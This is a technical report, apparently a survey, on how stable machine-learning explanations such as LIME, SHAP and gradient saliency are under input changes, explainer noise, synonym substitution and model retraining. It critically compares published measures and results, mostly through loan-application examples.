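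Values near zero in the explanation also cause problems. If a feature hardly matters, a rise in its score from 0.004 to 0.007 still counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Software often encodes categories as zeros and ones, and the formula then divides by zero. ε_min does not prevent this because it applies only to the denominator as a whole. Whoever implements the measure has to decide how to handle these cases.

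ROS replaces the change in account age with the change in the logit. If the logit moves from 0.5 to 0.7 between the two applicants, ROS is 0.90/0.2 ≈ 4.5. If it moves to 0.51, ROS is 90. The larger value seems right if the model processes the two applicants the same way, but similar outputs don't guarantee that. The sine model from the first section has pairs of inputs about 0.03 apart with equal outputs and opposite gradients. If its output were the logit, ROS for such a pair would be 2/ε_min, which is very large and depends on the tester's choice of ε_min, even though both gradients are correct.

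### Noise from the explainer

LIME can give two different explanations for the same applicant's unchanged file, because it draws new altered inputs each time it runs. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that the coefficients can differ in size or even sign between runs, which is partly why they leave LIME out of their experiments.

This noise can easily be mistaken for input instability. Suppose each of two scores varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two runs on the same input will then typically be about 0.1 apart. If the tester moves the input by 0.001 between runs, the Lipschitz ratio will be about 100, however smooth the model is, and a smaller step will make it larger. Max-sensitivity doesn't grow as the step shrinks, but it also includes the noise, and taking the largest of many differences selects the noisiest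 runs.

Simple methods can separate random noise from a real difference between the explanations. The tester can use the same random draws for both inputs, so that most of the noise cancels. Averaging the explanation over 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth. The tester can also report how far apart repeated runs on one input are, as a baseline for the differences between inputs. In the example of the two applicants, the explanations were 0.42 apart, so a baseline of 0.1 would account for little of the change.

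Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that tiny changes to an input drastically altered the explanations from most methods, "particularly LIME and SHAP". They ran both with only 100 samples per explanation, so some of the instability they measured may have been sampling noise.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study the noise by itself. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, fit a smooth distribution to each feature's 50 scores, and ask how much the distributions of two features overlap. If p and q are the two densities, the separation is

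d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q)

The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

The threshold is easier to judge when the scores are normally distributed. Conti and colleagues show that if two such scores have the same standard deviation σ and their means are Δ apart, their separation is d = 2 − 1/Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. A separation of 0.9 requires the means to be about 2.7σ apart. At that distance, if the noise in the two scores is independent, a single run ranks the two features correctly about 97% of the time.

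One study tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE (a method based on counterfactual explanations) and random scores on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every customer-churn and diabetes input, 74% of heart-disease inputs and 96% of mobile-phone inputs. DiCE did little better than chance on some data, tying with the random scores on 96% of the churn inputs and 82% of the phone inputs.

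SHAP's lead depends partly on its settings. On the churn and diabetes data, its scores were almost identical in every run because it used many samples relative to the small number of features. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that more sampling would eventually remove the variability they measured. Their results also show that a longer list of top features can be more reliable than a shorter one. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were clearly separated for only about 30%.

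Conti and colleagues never change the input, so a bank could conclude from their study that SHAP will give an applicant the same explanation if she asks twice, but not that it will give similar explanations to two nearly identical applicants.

### Which inputs to compare

Adding random noise is the simplest way to make similar inputs, but it ignores how features go together. It might turn a 20-year-old applicant with 1 year in work into a 19-year-old with 3 years in work and a mortgage. Training does little to constrain a model's output for such people, so an explainer may look unstable because of inputs that the bank will never receive.

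Vascotto and colleagues compare random neighbours with neighbours that stay close to the data. For the second kind, they divide a validation set into clusters of about ten and pick the most central member of each, called the medoid. To alter an input, they choose a medoid from a nearby cluster at random, move the numerical features a small part of the way towards it (5% by default), and occasionally copy one of its categories. They generate 100 neighbours, discard those with a different predicted class, and average the Spearman correlation between the original explanation and each of the others:

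R(x) = (1/n) Σ ρ(e(x), e(x′))

where n is the number of neighbours left. They state that the score lies between 0 and 1, although rank correlations, and so their average, can be negative.

On Adult, a census dataset used to predict incomes, explanations were more stable on average across neighbours generated near the data than across random ones. Vascotto and colleagues expected this, and list it among the properties that a good measure should have. However, the random neighbours may also be farther from the original input, because a random flip always changes a category, while copying one from a medoid often leaves it the same. Part of the gap could therefore come from the size of the changes rather than how realistic they are.

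The same-class rule also affects the score. Vascotto and colleagues set the size of the changes so that the rule keeps at least 95% of neighbours on average, but it can discard far more than 5% for an individual input. One example is the applicant on $40,900 at the bank with the $41,000 cut-off. If her neighbours' incomes are spread evenly within $500 of hers, the rule discards the 40% above the cut-off, including everyone whose explanation is most likely to differ from hers, so her score reflects only applicants below it.

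Researchers disagree on whether the older measures should require the prediction to stay the same. The formula above has no such condition, but Agarwal and colleagues include it when they restate the Lipschitz ratio, and the DFKI catalogue lists the ratio among the measures that require it. Two people who report "the local Lipschitz ratio" may therefore have tested different sets of neighbours. Some later measures are stricter and require similar logits as well as the same class.

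If the score is a maximum, it also depends on how many neighbours are sampled. Sampling can only underestimate a maximum, and tends to do so more with fewer neighbours, so scores from 50 neighbours and from 500 are not comparable. An average doesn't have this bias.

Even when tests use the same neighbours and take an average, the results depend on what the tester compares. Vascotto and colleagues combined three explainers for neural networks in two ways. The first, which they call the "ensemble", ranks features by the size of their scores and combines the ranks. The second averages the scores with their signs. They call an input robust if its stability score is at least 0.8, both as measured and as estimated from the scores of similar validation inputs.

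| Dataset | Robust inputs, combined ranks | Robust inputs, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100.0% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% |
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% |
| Bank marketing | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Ocean | 79.1% | 53.5% |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither method of combining is consistently more stable. The mushroom result is striking because the networks classified every mushroom in the training data correctly. But all 21 features in that dataset are categorical, and each had a 15% chance of taking the medoid's value. A typical neighbour therefore took about three of its feature values from the medoid, which is not a small change.

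### Experiments on images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that people cannot see and that alter the explanation but not the predicted label. They took 512 ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly and explained the predictions with the gradient and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes the difference in output between the two images back through the network, layer by layer.

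The baseline test randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

Top-k agreement, the overlap between two lists of the highest-scoring pixels, can make a small change in a saliency map look large. An image for SqueezeNet has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated lists of 1,000 would have only about 2% in common. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of the saliency map moved, and found that random noise shifted scores among nearby pixels but did not substantially change the map's overall shape. A doctor who wanted to know which part of a scan mattered might not notice the difference.

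Deliberate attacks changed the explanations much more. Each attack altered the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that would most change the explanation, and kept the version whose explanation had changed most while the network still gave it the original label. One attack lowered the scores of the top pixels, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third shifted the map towards a chosen region. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but all three explanation methods now highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

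Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training images affected it most. They used 200 test images and a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. After an attack with a limit of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five. For one sunflower image, the attack changed the most influential training images from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased. Random changes affected the influence rankings less than they affected the saliency maps, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8.

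These explanations may still have been correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity for both the original and the altered image, and they attribute the difference to the network itself (to what this report calls its curvature). The attacks show that someone who can edit an image can choose what the explanation highlights, but not how often explanations would change this way by accident, which the random baseline is better suited to measure.

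Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw a similar effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A little random noise changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from most methods. They proposed a different kind of model, a self-explaining network, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, like a linear model. The coefficients depend on the input, but training penalises the network for not behaving like a linear model near each input. The coefficients serve as the explanation and were much more stable, measured by the Lipschitz ratio, than the explanations from any other method tested. On MNIST, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 99.11% to 98.7%.

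### Comparing explainers

SmoothGrad comes out well in two comparisons. Yeh and colleagues measured its max-sensitivity together with its "infidelity", which is the error an explanation makes when someone uses it to predict the effect of a large change in the input. For a random change I and an explanation e(x), infidelity is

INFD = E[(I·e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product I·e(x) is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score. The rest of the bracket subtracts the actual change in the output.

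On MNIST, smoothing lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradients by the input, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 1.15 with and without smoothing, although they say that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset.

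A smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is provably no greater than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around the input x, so a few extreme points in the neighbourhood have less effect. Smoothing also lowers infidelity if the explanation varies much more than the model does and the explanation's errors at different points partly cancel.

Sarpong and Commey take this to mean that the choice is between being faithful at x and being faithful on average around it, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. In the sine model, for example, smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.03 shrinks the gradient's maximum size from 1 to about 0.01. The smoothed gradient is stable and correctly shows that the output hardly changes over larger distances, but it no longer gives the slope at x.

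An explanation can have low infidelity and still be unstable. On ImageNet, an explanation that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are missing had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33, making it the least stable by that measure. On MNIST, the same design was the best of its group on both measures.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers and a control that assigned random scores, using tabular data from German credit records, COMPAS and Adult. They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer on each dataset, picked 100 test inputs and generated 50 neighbours for each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by RRS and ROS, and beat the other methods by 12.7% on average.

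SmoothGrad had an advantage in this test. Agarwal and colleagues set its noise level to 0.05, the same value they used to generate the neighbours of numerical features. If an explainer averages over roughly the region the neighbours come from, its explanations will change little within that region. The ranking might differ for neighbours further away, or for smoothing over a smaller region.

They also report that RIS values were lower than RRS and ROS values for every method. The three measures divide the same change in explanation by different quantities, so their values have no common scale, and the lower RIS values don't mean that the explanations were more stable relative to the inputs.

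### Text and language models

Words can't change by small amounts the way pixel values and incomes can, so a test on text usually replaces a word with a synonym. The tester then has to decide whether the old and new words count as the same feature. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) shows that this decision can determine the result.

In one of his examples, a patient writes that she feels "really sick", has a rash all over her body and is "worried" about it. An attack changes these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed". The highest-scoring words before and after are:

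| Rank | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The Jaccard index divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either list. Here it is 4/10 = 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the attack counts as having changed the explanation. But "alarmed" has replaced "worried" in the same position. Burger gives partial credit for synonyms, which raises the index to 0.64, so the attack fails. The DFKI catalogue includes another option, which is to compare only features that did not change. The four words on both lists are in the same order except that "rash" and "body" have swapped places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

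Burger generated 1,200 attacks on each of two datasets, one of tweets and one of patients' descriptions of symptoms. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Burger then scored the attacks again, giving credit for synonyms. "Rank-biased overlap" in the table compares the two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. In the version shown, the first place carries half the weight.

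| Measure | Success on tweets, before → after | Success on symptoms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% → 1% | 64% → 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total shift in rank) | 59% → 3% | 67% → 2% |
| Kendall's tau distance | 98% → 88% | 100% → 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap | 30% → 27% | 18% → 17% |

By the Jaccard index, more than half of the attacks on tweets succeed before the correction and almost none succeed after it. By Kendall's measure, nearly all succeed both before and after it, but Burger considers this measure poorly suited to the task because it exaggerates small changes in order.

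The corrected figures may overstate how stable the explanations are. The similarity scores come from word embeddings, which assign some similarity even to words that are not synonyms. Using a thesaurus instead gave Jaccard success rates of 34% and 28%. The attacks also targeted the uncorrected measures, and attacks on the corrected ones might do better.

Some of the changes are real even after allowing for synonyms. In another example, an attack replaces "a lot of heartburn" with "a batch of indigestion". "Heartburn" was the most important word in the original explanation, but "indigestion" ranks fifth in the new one, just below "batch". Giving credit for the synonyms therefore raises rank-biased overlap only from 0.16 to 0.17.

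These results apply to a small classifier and to single-word replacements. Someone who rephrases a question to a large language model may change the sentence's length, word order and most of its words. Burger's method pairs each old word with its replacement, but a full paraphrase provides no such pairs. A test of attributions under paraphrase would first have to match phrases by meaning, and its stability scores would depend on how accurate those matches were.

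## Stability after retraining on new data

When a bank retrains its model, the explanation an applicant receives can change even though her file has not. In 2023, Meyer and colleagues derived a bound on how much retraining can change gradient explanations and tested the bound's predictions on small neural networks.

There are two common ways to update a network. Fine-tuning continues training on the new data from the old model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), while retraining from scratch discards those parameters and starts again. In the theory, which is about fine-tuning, a small change in the data leads to a small change in the parameters, which leads to a small change in the gradients.

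### From the data to the parameters

Meyer and colleagues measure the change in the data with the Hungarian distance. It pairs each row of the old dataset with one row of the new dataset so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible:

d(D₁, D₂) = min Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖

where the minimum runs over all orderings of the new rows. Suppose the old data contain incomes of $30,000, $50,000 and $80,000, and the new data list $85,000, $32,000 and $50,000. Pairing them in the order listed gives a total of $103,000, but the best pairing gives $7,000.

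In their proof, but not in their printed definition, Meyer and colleagues divide this total by the number of rows. The average makes more sense, because a total would grow with the size of the dataset. If 10,000 applicants each move by 0.1, the total is 1,000 and the average is 0.1. The proof also treats each applicant's outcome as part of the row. Without the outcomes, the distance would be zero if a recession made exactly the same kinds of applicants default more often.

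The bound on the change in parameters is

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d(D₁, D₂) / γ) + C

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the old and new parameters, and L is the old model's Lipschitz constant. Weight decay adds a penalty of γ‖θ‖² to the loss (the error that training minimises) to keep the weights small, and γ sets its strength. C is close to zero if the old and new models reach about the same loss.

The proof starts by running the old model on the new data. Each row has moved only a little, so the average loss rises by at most L · d. The new parameters minimize the loss on the new data, and the old parameters' loss is at most about L · d above that minimum. Weight decay makes the loss rise by at least γ times the squared distance from the minimum, so the old parameters are at most about √(L · d/γ) from the new ones.

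If L is 1, the distance d between the datasets is 0.04, and the weight decay γ is 0.01, the parameters can move by at most 2, ignoring C. Either quadrupling d or cutting γ to a quarter doubles this bound to 4. Without weight decay, the bound is infinite.

Meyer and colleagues assume that the loss is quadratic near its minimum and that training always finds a unique minimum. The second assumption is false for ordinary neural networks. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with all their connections, the parameters change but the network computes the same function, so there are many equally good minima. Fine-tuning reduces this problem because it starts near the old minimum, whereas retraining from scratch may end up at a different one.

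One step of the proof also needs a stronger assumption than it states. The valley is at least as steep as the penalty only if the loss without the penalty doesn't curve downwards in any direction at θ₂. Meyer and colleagues say this follows because θ₂ is optimal, but θ₂ minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the loss alone could curve downwards in some direction and make the valley shallower than the bound assumes.

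### From the parameters to the gradients

The second step uses what Meyer and colleagues call the gradient-parameter Lipschitz constant, written K here. It measures how much the gradient explanation changes per unit of change in the parameters:

K = E‖∇_θ∇ₓf(x; θ)‖

The average runs over inputs and over all the parameters on the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. The change in the gradient then satisfies

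E‖∇ₓf(x; θ₁) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

If the parameters move by 2 and K is 0.1, the gradients change by at most 0.2 on average. An individual applicant's gradient can change by more, because K is an average rather than a maximum.

K is hard to analyse for most networks, so Meyer and colleagues bound it only for networks with one hidden layer and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. In that case, K is at most the average of ‖θ‖ + βφ(θ). The path norm, φ, is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. β is an upper bound on the curvature of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input.

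The common ReLU activation has a sharp corner at zero, where its curvature is infinite. The second step therefore gives no finite bound for ReLU networks, although they are the default in Meyer and colleagues' experiments. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, rounds off the corner. A smaller β makes the corner rounder, and a very large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU.

Together, the two steps predict that explanations will be more stable if the data change less, if the old model has a smaller Lipschitz constant, and if the activation function curves less. Weight decay should help in both steps, since it limits the change in parameters and keeps K small by shrinking the weights.

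These conditions are sufficient for stable explanations but not necessary. Swapping two hidden units can change the parameters a lot without changing any gradient, so a bank can't conclude from a large change in parameters that its explanations have changed. Meyer and colleagues use the bounds only to predict which training choices will help, not as numerical estimates.

### Tests on three datasets

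Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on three datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 units. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,928 rows and 18 features, which the network uses to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 loan applications with 23 features, and the Adult census dataset has 32,561 people with six features.

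The HELOC and Adult experiments simulated drift by adding Gaussian noise to every training row. Each of ten trials compared one original model with ten models trained on different noisy versions of the data. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise moves a HELOC applicant by about 0.48 (0.1 × √23). This is a rather artificial kind of drift, because it blurs the relationship between income and repayment without systematically changing it.

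The WHO test uses a real change over time. The old model is trained only on data from before 2012, and the new one is trained on the full dataset. The Hungarian distance doesn't directly apply because it requires two datasets of the same size.

For the fine-tuning experiments, Meyer and colleagues trained the original models for a long time, so that they would come close to a minimum as the theory requires. They then repeated the tests with shorter training and retraining from scratch, using the same initial weights for the old and new models. The results on WHO, with ReLU networks, were:

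| | No weight decay | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter change, fine-tuning | 1.69 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| Gradient change, fine-tuning | 0.201 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| Parameter change, from scratch | 3.97 | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Gradient change, from scratch | 0.295 | 0.150 | 0.003 |

Stronger weight decay reduced both kinds of change, as predicted. When models were retrained from scratch, the strongest setting made the change in the gradient about a hundred times smaller.

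Part of this reduction may come from the scale of the gradients. Weight decay makes weights smaller, which tends to make gradients smaller too. The distance between the gradients before and after retraining then shrinks, even if the order of the features changes as much as it would without weight decay. An applicant who is told only which features mattered most would notice an improvement only if those features changed less, so the top features have to be compared as well.

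### Three scores for the same explanations

Meyer and colleagues compare top features with the three scores from the first section: sign agreement (SA), consistent direction of contribution (CDC) and signed-set agreement (SSA). CDC depends only on the signs, while SSA also requires the same top-k set. Both are all-or-nothing, so their averages over test cases give the share of cases that pass.

Meyer and colleagues also report these scores for the WHO models retrained from scratch. The table below gives the scores for the plain gradient, which they call "saliency", apparently for the top three features. The softplus networks use a weight decay of 0.001.

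| | ReLU, γ = 0 | ReLU, γ = 0.001 | ReLU, γ = 0.01 | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient change | 0.295 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.102 | 0.076 |
| SA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| SSA | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy of new model | 93.7% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

Increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.001 halves the gradient change but makes the top features no more stable. Increasing it to 0.01 reduces the gradient change a hundredfold but raises SA by only 0.10. Strong weight decay reduces the distance between gradients far more than softplus does, but softplus with β = 5 keeps more of the top features. Both lower accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the ReLU network at a weight decay of 0.001.

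The choice of score has an even larger effect on HELOC. These are the top-5 results for ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001 and noise of 0.1, retrained from scratch:

| Explainer | SA | CDC | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

On average, saliency keeps more than half of an applicant's top five features, as measured by SA, but it keeps all five for only about one applicant in a hundred, as measured by SSA. These results are compatible because losing even one feature reduces an applicant's SSA score to zero. If each feature had an independent 55% chance of surviving, all five would survive only about 5% of the time. LIME is more stable than saliency by SA but much less stable by CDC, so the ranking of the explainers also depends on the score.

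SmoothGrad does well on all three scores. Nine in ten applicants keep exactly the same top five features. The average SA of 0.94 implies that the remaining tenth keep only about two of their five on average, so a few applicants still get a very different explanation. Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is more stable because it averages gradients over a neighbourhood. They don't test whether its explanations are faithful to the models.

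Part of the change in LIME's explanations may be unrelated to retraining. Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's lower stability mostly to the number of samples it uses.

The scores for Adult look much better, partly because the dataset has only six features, so any two top-5 sets share at least four. Saliency's top-5 SA on Adult is 0.85, but its SSA is only 0.38.

### Practical advice

Meyer and colleagues recommend training models using softplus with the smallest possible β, and as much weight decay as accuracy allows. They also recommend fine-tuning over retraining from scratch where possible.

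The WHO results support the advice on softplus and weight decay, but the evidence for fine-tuning is weaker. Fine-tuning always changed the parameters less, but with a weight decay of 0.01 the gradients changed by 0.010 after fine-tuning and 0.003 after retraining from scratch. The comparison also isn't fair, because the original WHO models trained for 4,000 passes through the data in the fine-tuning experiment and 80 in the retraining experiment. Meyer and colleagues give top-k scores only for retraining from scratch, so their results don't show which method keeps more of an applicant's top features.

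Higher learning rates (larger steps during training), smaller batches (fewer rows per step), and longer training of the original model also made explanations less stable on noisy HELOC data. Meyer and colleagues think each of these gives the two training runs more opportunity to diverge. In one test, the new model's explanations were closest to the old model's after about 20 passes through the data and then grew less similar, even when the old model had trained for 60 passes.

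All of these results come from pairs of models that started with the same initial weights. If a bank retrains from new initial weights, the random seed will also change the explanations, so they may be less stable than these scores indicate.

The theory doesn't cover tree-based models, because they have no useful gradients. Meyer and colleagues limited the complexity of such models on HELOC, hoping this would have a similar effect to weight decay. Shallower decision trees had more stable explanations when the noise was small, but the benefit could disappear with more noise. Random forests, which average many trees, were generally more stable than single trees. For XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, stronger regularisation made SHAP more stable but had no predictable effect on LIME.

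They also tested only tabular data and one real shift. Later work covers other models and longer series of updates, but it mostly addresses different questions, so it tests their conclusions about weight decay and softplus only indirectly.

### Drift over several updates

Some research on drift involves no new model. *Explanation Shift* uses its title term for a difference between the explanations of a model's predictions on training data and those on new data. This difference can arise while the model is fixed, for example because different people are applying for loans. It doesn't mean that any one applicant's explanation has changed.

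Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studies both a fixed model and retrained ones. Ozechi trained a model on the first 60% of a time-ordered card-fraud dataset and divided the rest into four periods. The model is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if only a few splits are needed to separate it from the others. The explainer scores each feature by its part in those splits.

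Ozechi then tested whether old explanations still described retrained models. He took the five highest-scoring features from the old explanation, replaced their values with typical ones, and measured the change in the new model's score. He did the same with the new model's top five features and with five random features.

| Features replaced | Average change in the new model's score |
|---|---|
| Top five from the new explanation | 3.6% to 4.1% |
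| Top five from the old explanation | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Five random features | about 0.2% |

The old explanations kept between 72% and 77% of the effect of the new ones, with no sign of decline over the four periods. An old explanation is therefore still informative about the new model, but less so than a new one. Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every update if people need accurate ones.

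It is less clear that drift causes the gap. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random, so a second forest trained on the same data would probably also match its own explanations better than the first forest's. A gap caused by this randomness would not grow with drift, which fits the result. The drift may also have been mild. Most features had changed by a statistically significant amount, but with 59,054 transactions in each period, even a small change is significant.

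*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports much less stability. In a simulation with features correlated at 0.9, a model was retrained 50 times, with 5% more noise in the data each time. The rank correlation of the feature importances was 1 in the first round, 0.65 in the tenth, and 0.18 in the thirty-first, before rising to 0.42 by the last. When two features carry almost the same information, a model can rely on either, so a little noise may reverse their ranking.

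By contrast, *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) reports fairly stable explanations for an industrial model that predicts a property of flue gas and is updated every five or eight days. The sizes of the SHAP scores varied, but the order of the important features stayed nearly the same, even though the data and their relationship to the target had drifted. The updates used transfer learning, which builds on an existing model, so the result is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' advice to fine-tune. It doesn't show that the explanations were accurate, although the paper treats their consistency as a sign that they were.

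Some evidence from image models suggests that explanations change less when the model's parameters change less. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compares medical-image networks that adapt to new data while in use. Explanations changed most in two convolutional networks, where adaptation altered features throughout the network. They hardly changed in transformers, where adaptation affected only the last layer and a small set of other parameters. However, because the two kinds of network also adapted by different amounts, it is hard to tell which difference explains the result. Near-perfect stability may also mean that the model has barely adapted.

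Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023), in *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, studied networks that learn new classes one group at a time. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data, kept SHAP scores stable in feedforward and convolutional networks, but not in fully trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Scores were more stable in recurrent networks with parts left at random values, which suggests that updating less of the model helps.

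In recent work, the choice of score still affects which model appears most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares overall feature rankings when only the random seed varies. A linear model was the most stable over all 47 features, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, because most of their instability was among features of little importance.

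### Retraining that keeps explanations steady

A bank can also make stability a goal when it chooses its new model. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, train many candidate models each time new data arrive. From each batch they choose one model, so that consecutive models are as similar as possible:

minimise Σ d(f_b, f_{b+1}), subject to error(f_b) ≤ (1 + α) × the lowest error in batch b

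The tolerance α limits how much accuracy they will give up for stability. The distance d can compare the models' internal structure or the importance they give to each feature. Suppose a bank has two candidates in January and two in July:

| Candidate | Error | Importance of income | Importance of credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January A | 10.0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| January B | 10.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
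| July C | 9.9% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| July D | 10.0% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Choosing the most accurate model each time gives A and then C, whose importances have a squared distance of 0.32. With a tolerance of 2%, the bank can instead choose B and then D, whose squared distance is only 0.005. With more batches and candidates, the choice becomes a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly. The method depends on having several models that are about equally accurate but work differently.

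Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on yearbook photos, news headlines and 865,954 daily patient records from a US hospital system, where they also put it into production to predict patients' risk of dying. They report that giving up 2% of predictive performance improved stability by 30% on average. Their detailed results suggest that a smaller loss is enough, since a tolerance of 5% already improved stability by 30% and reduced performance by only 0.6%. The 2% figure matches a tolerance of 10%, and most of that loss comes from one neural network that lost 15% on the hospital data. XGBoost's stability improved least, by at most 14% on average.

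These figures measure how similar consecutive models are, which doesn't guarantee that individual explanations stay the same. In a separate test, Bertsimas and colleagues chose XGBoost models with similar feature importances and compared their SHAP scores. The scores changed by an average of 0.081 between consecutive models, compared with 0.086 under ordinary retraining. They take this as evidence that keeping feature importances stable also makes SHAP scores more stable, but a reduction of about 6% would be hard for an applicant to notice.

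Each time new data arrive, the method chooses the whole sequence again, so the next model in use may not be close to the current one. Bertsimas and colleagues checked this for ten updates of XGBoost. Their method produced a smaller change than ordinary retraining in eight updates, the same change in one and a larger change in one.

Another approach trains the new model to reproduce the old model's explanations. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that this can reinforce mistakes in image classifiers. For example, if the old model's saliency map for a photo of a guitar highlights the background, the new model is trained to highlight it too. The paper proposes training the model to match concepts chosen independently of its current state, such as "curved beak" for a kind of bird. It reports better explanations and accuracy than existing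 methods on five benchmarks. The aim is to keep explanations close to features that ought to matter, so an explanation that starts out wrong would have to change.

Researchers can adjust the explainer instead of the model. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, updates SHAP's background data as the borrower population changes and reports more stable explanations over time. But in the linear loan model, new background data change an applicant's SHAP scores even when her file and the model stay the same, so updating the data doesn't necessarily make her own explanation more stable.

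Where a bank can't prevent a change, it can at least examine it. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old model's attribution from the new one's and compare the result with the change in the model's output:

Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)

In the example from the first section, retraining moved the credit score's attribution from 0.3 to −0.3 and left the other three attributions unchanged. If these are SHAP values and the average prediction hasn't changed, the new model's output for the applicant must be 0.6 lower than the old model's, and the change in the explanation reflects that drop.

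Hemmat and Fatemi use a simpler explainer, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output falls. They tested 45 pairs of models on three small datasets. In five pairs whose settings differed only superficially, both models had the same top ten features. When the settings differed more, such as in the rule a random forest used to choose features, the attributions changed most for the inputs whose outputs changed most, with correlations up to 0.998.

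A high correlation is partly built into this method. Each score is the output for the original input minus the output with one feature replaced, so a change in the original output tends to change every score at once. The two models in each of the 45 pairs use the same data and differ only in their training settings, so the results don't show how well the method would identify changes caused by new data.

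## Different explanations from equally accurate models

Suppose a bank retrains its loan model with the same data, software and settings but a different random seed. The two models are about equally accurate. Both reject the same applicant, but the explainer gives her income as the main reason under one model and her monthly deposits under the other. Drift can't be the cause because the data haven't changed, and the bank can't use accuracy to choose between the models.

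Equally accurate models can give different explanations, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral credit the statistician Leo Breiman with introducing the idea and Cynthia Rudin with popularizing it in research on explanations.

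### How the seed changes a model

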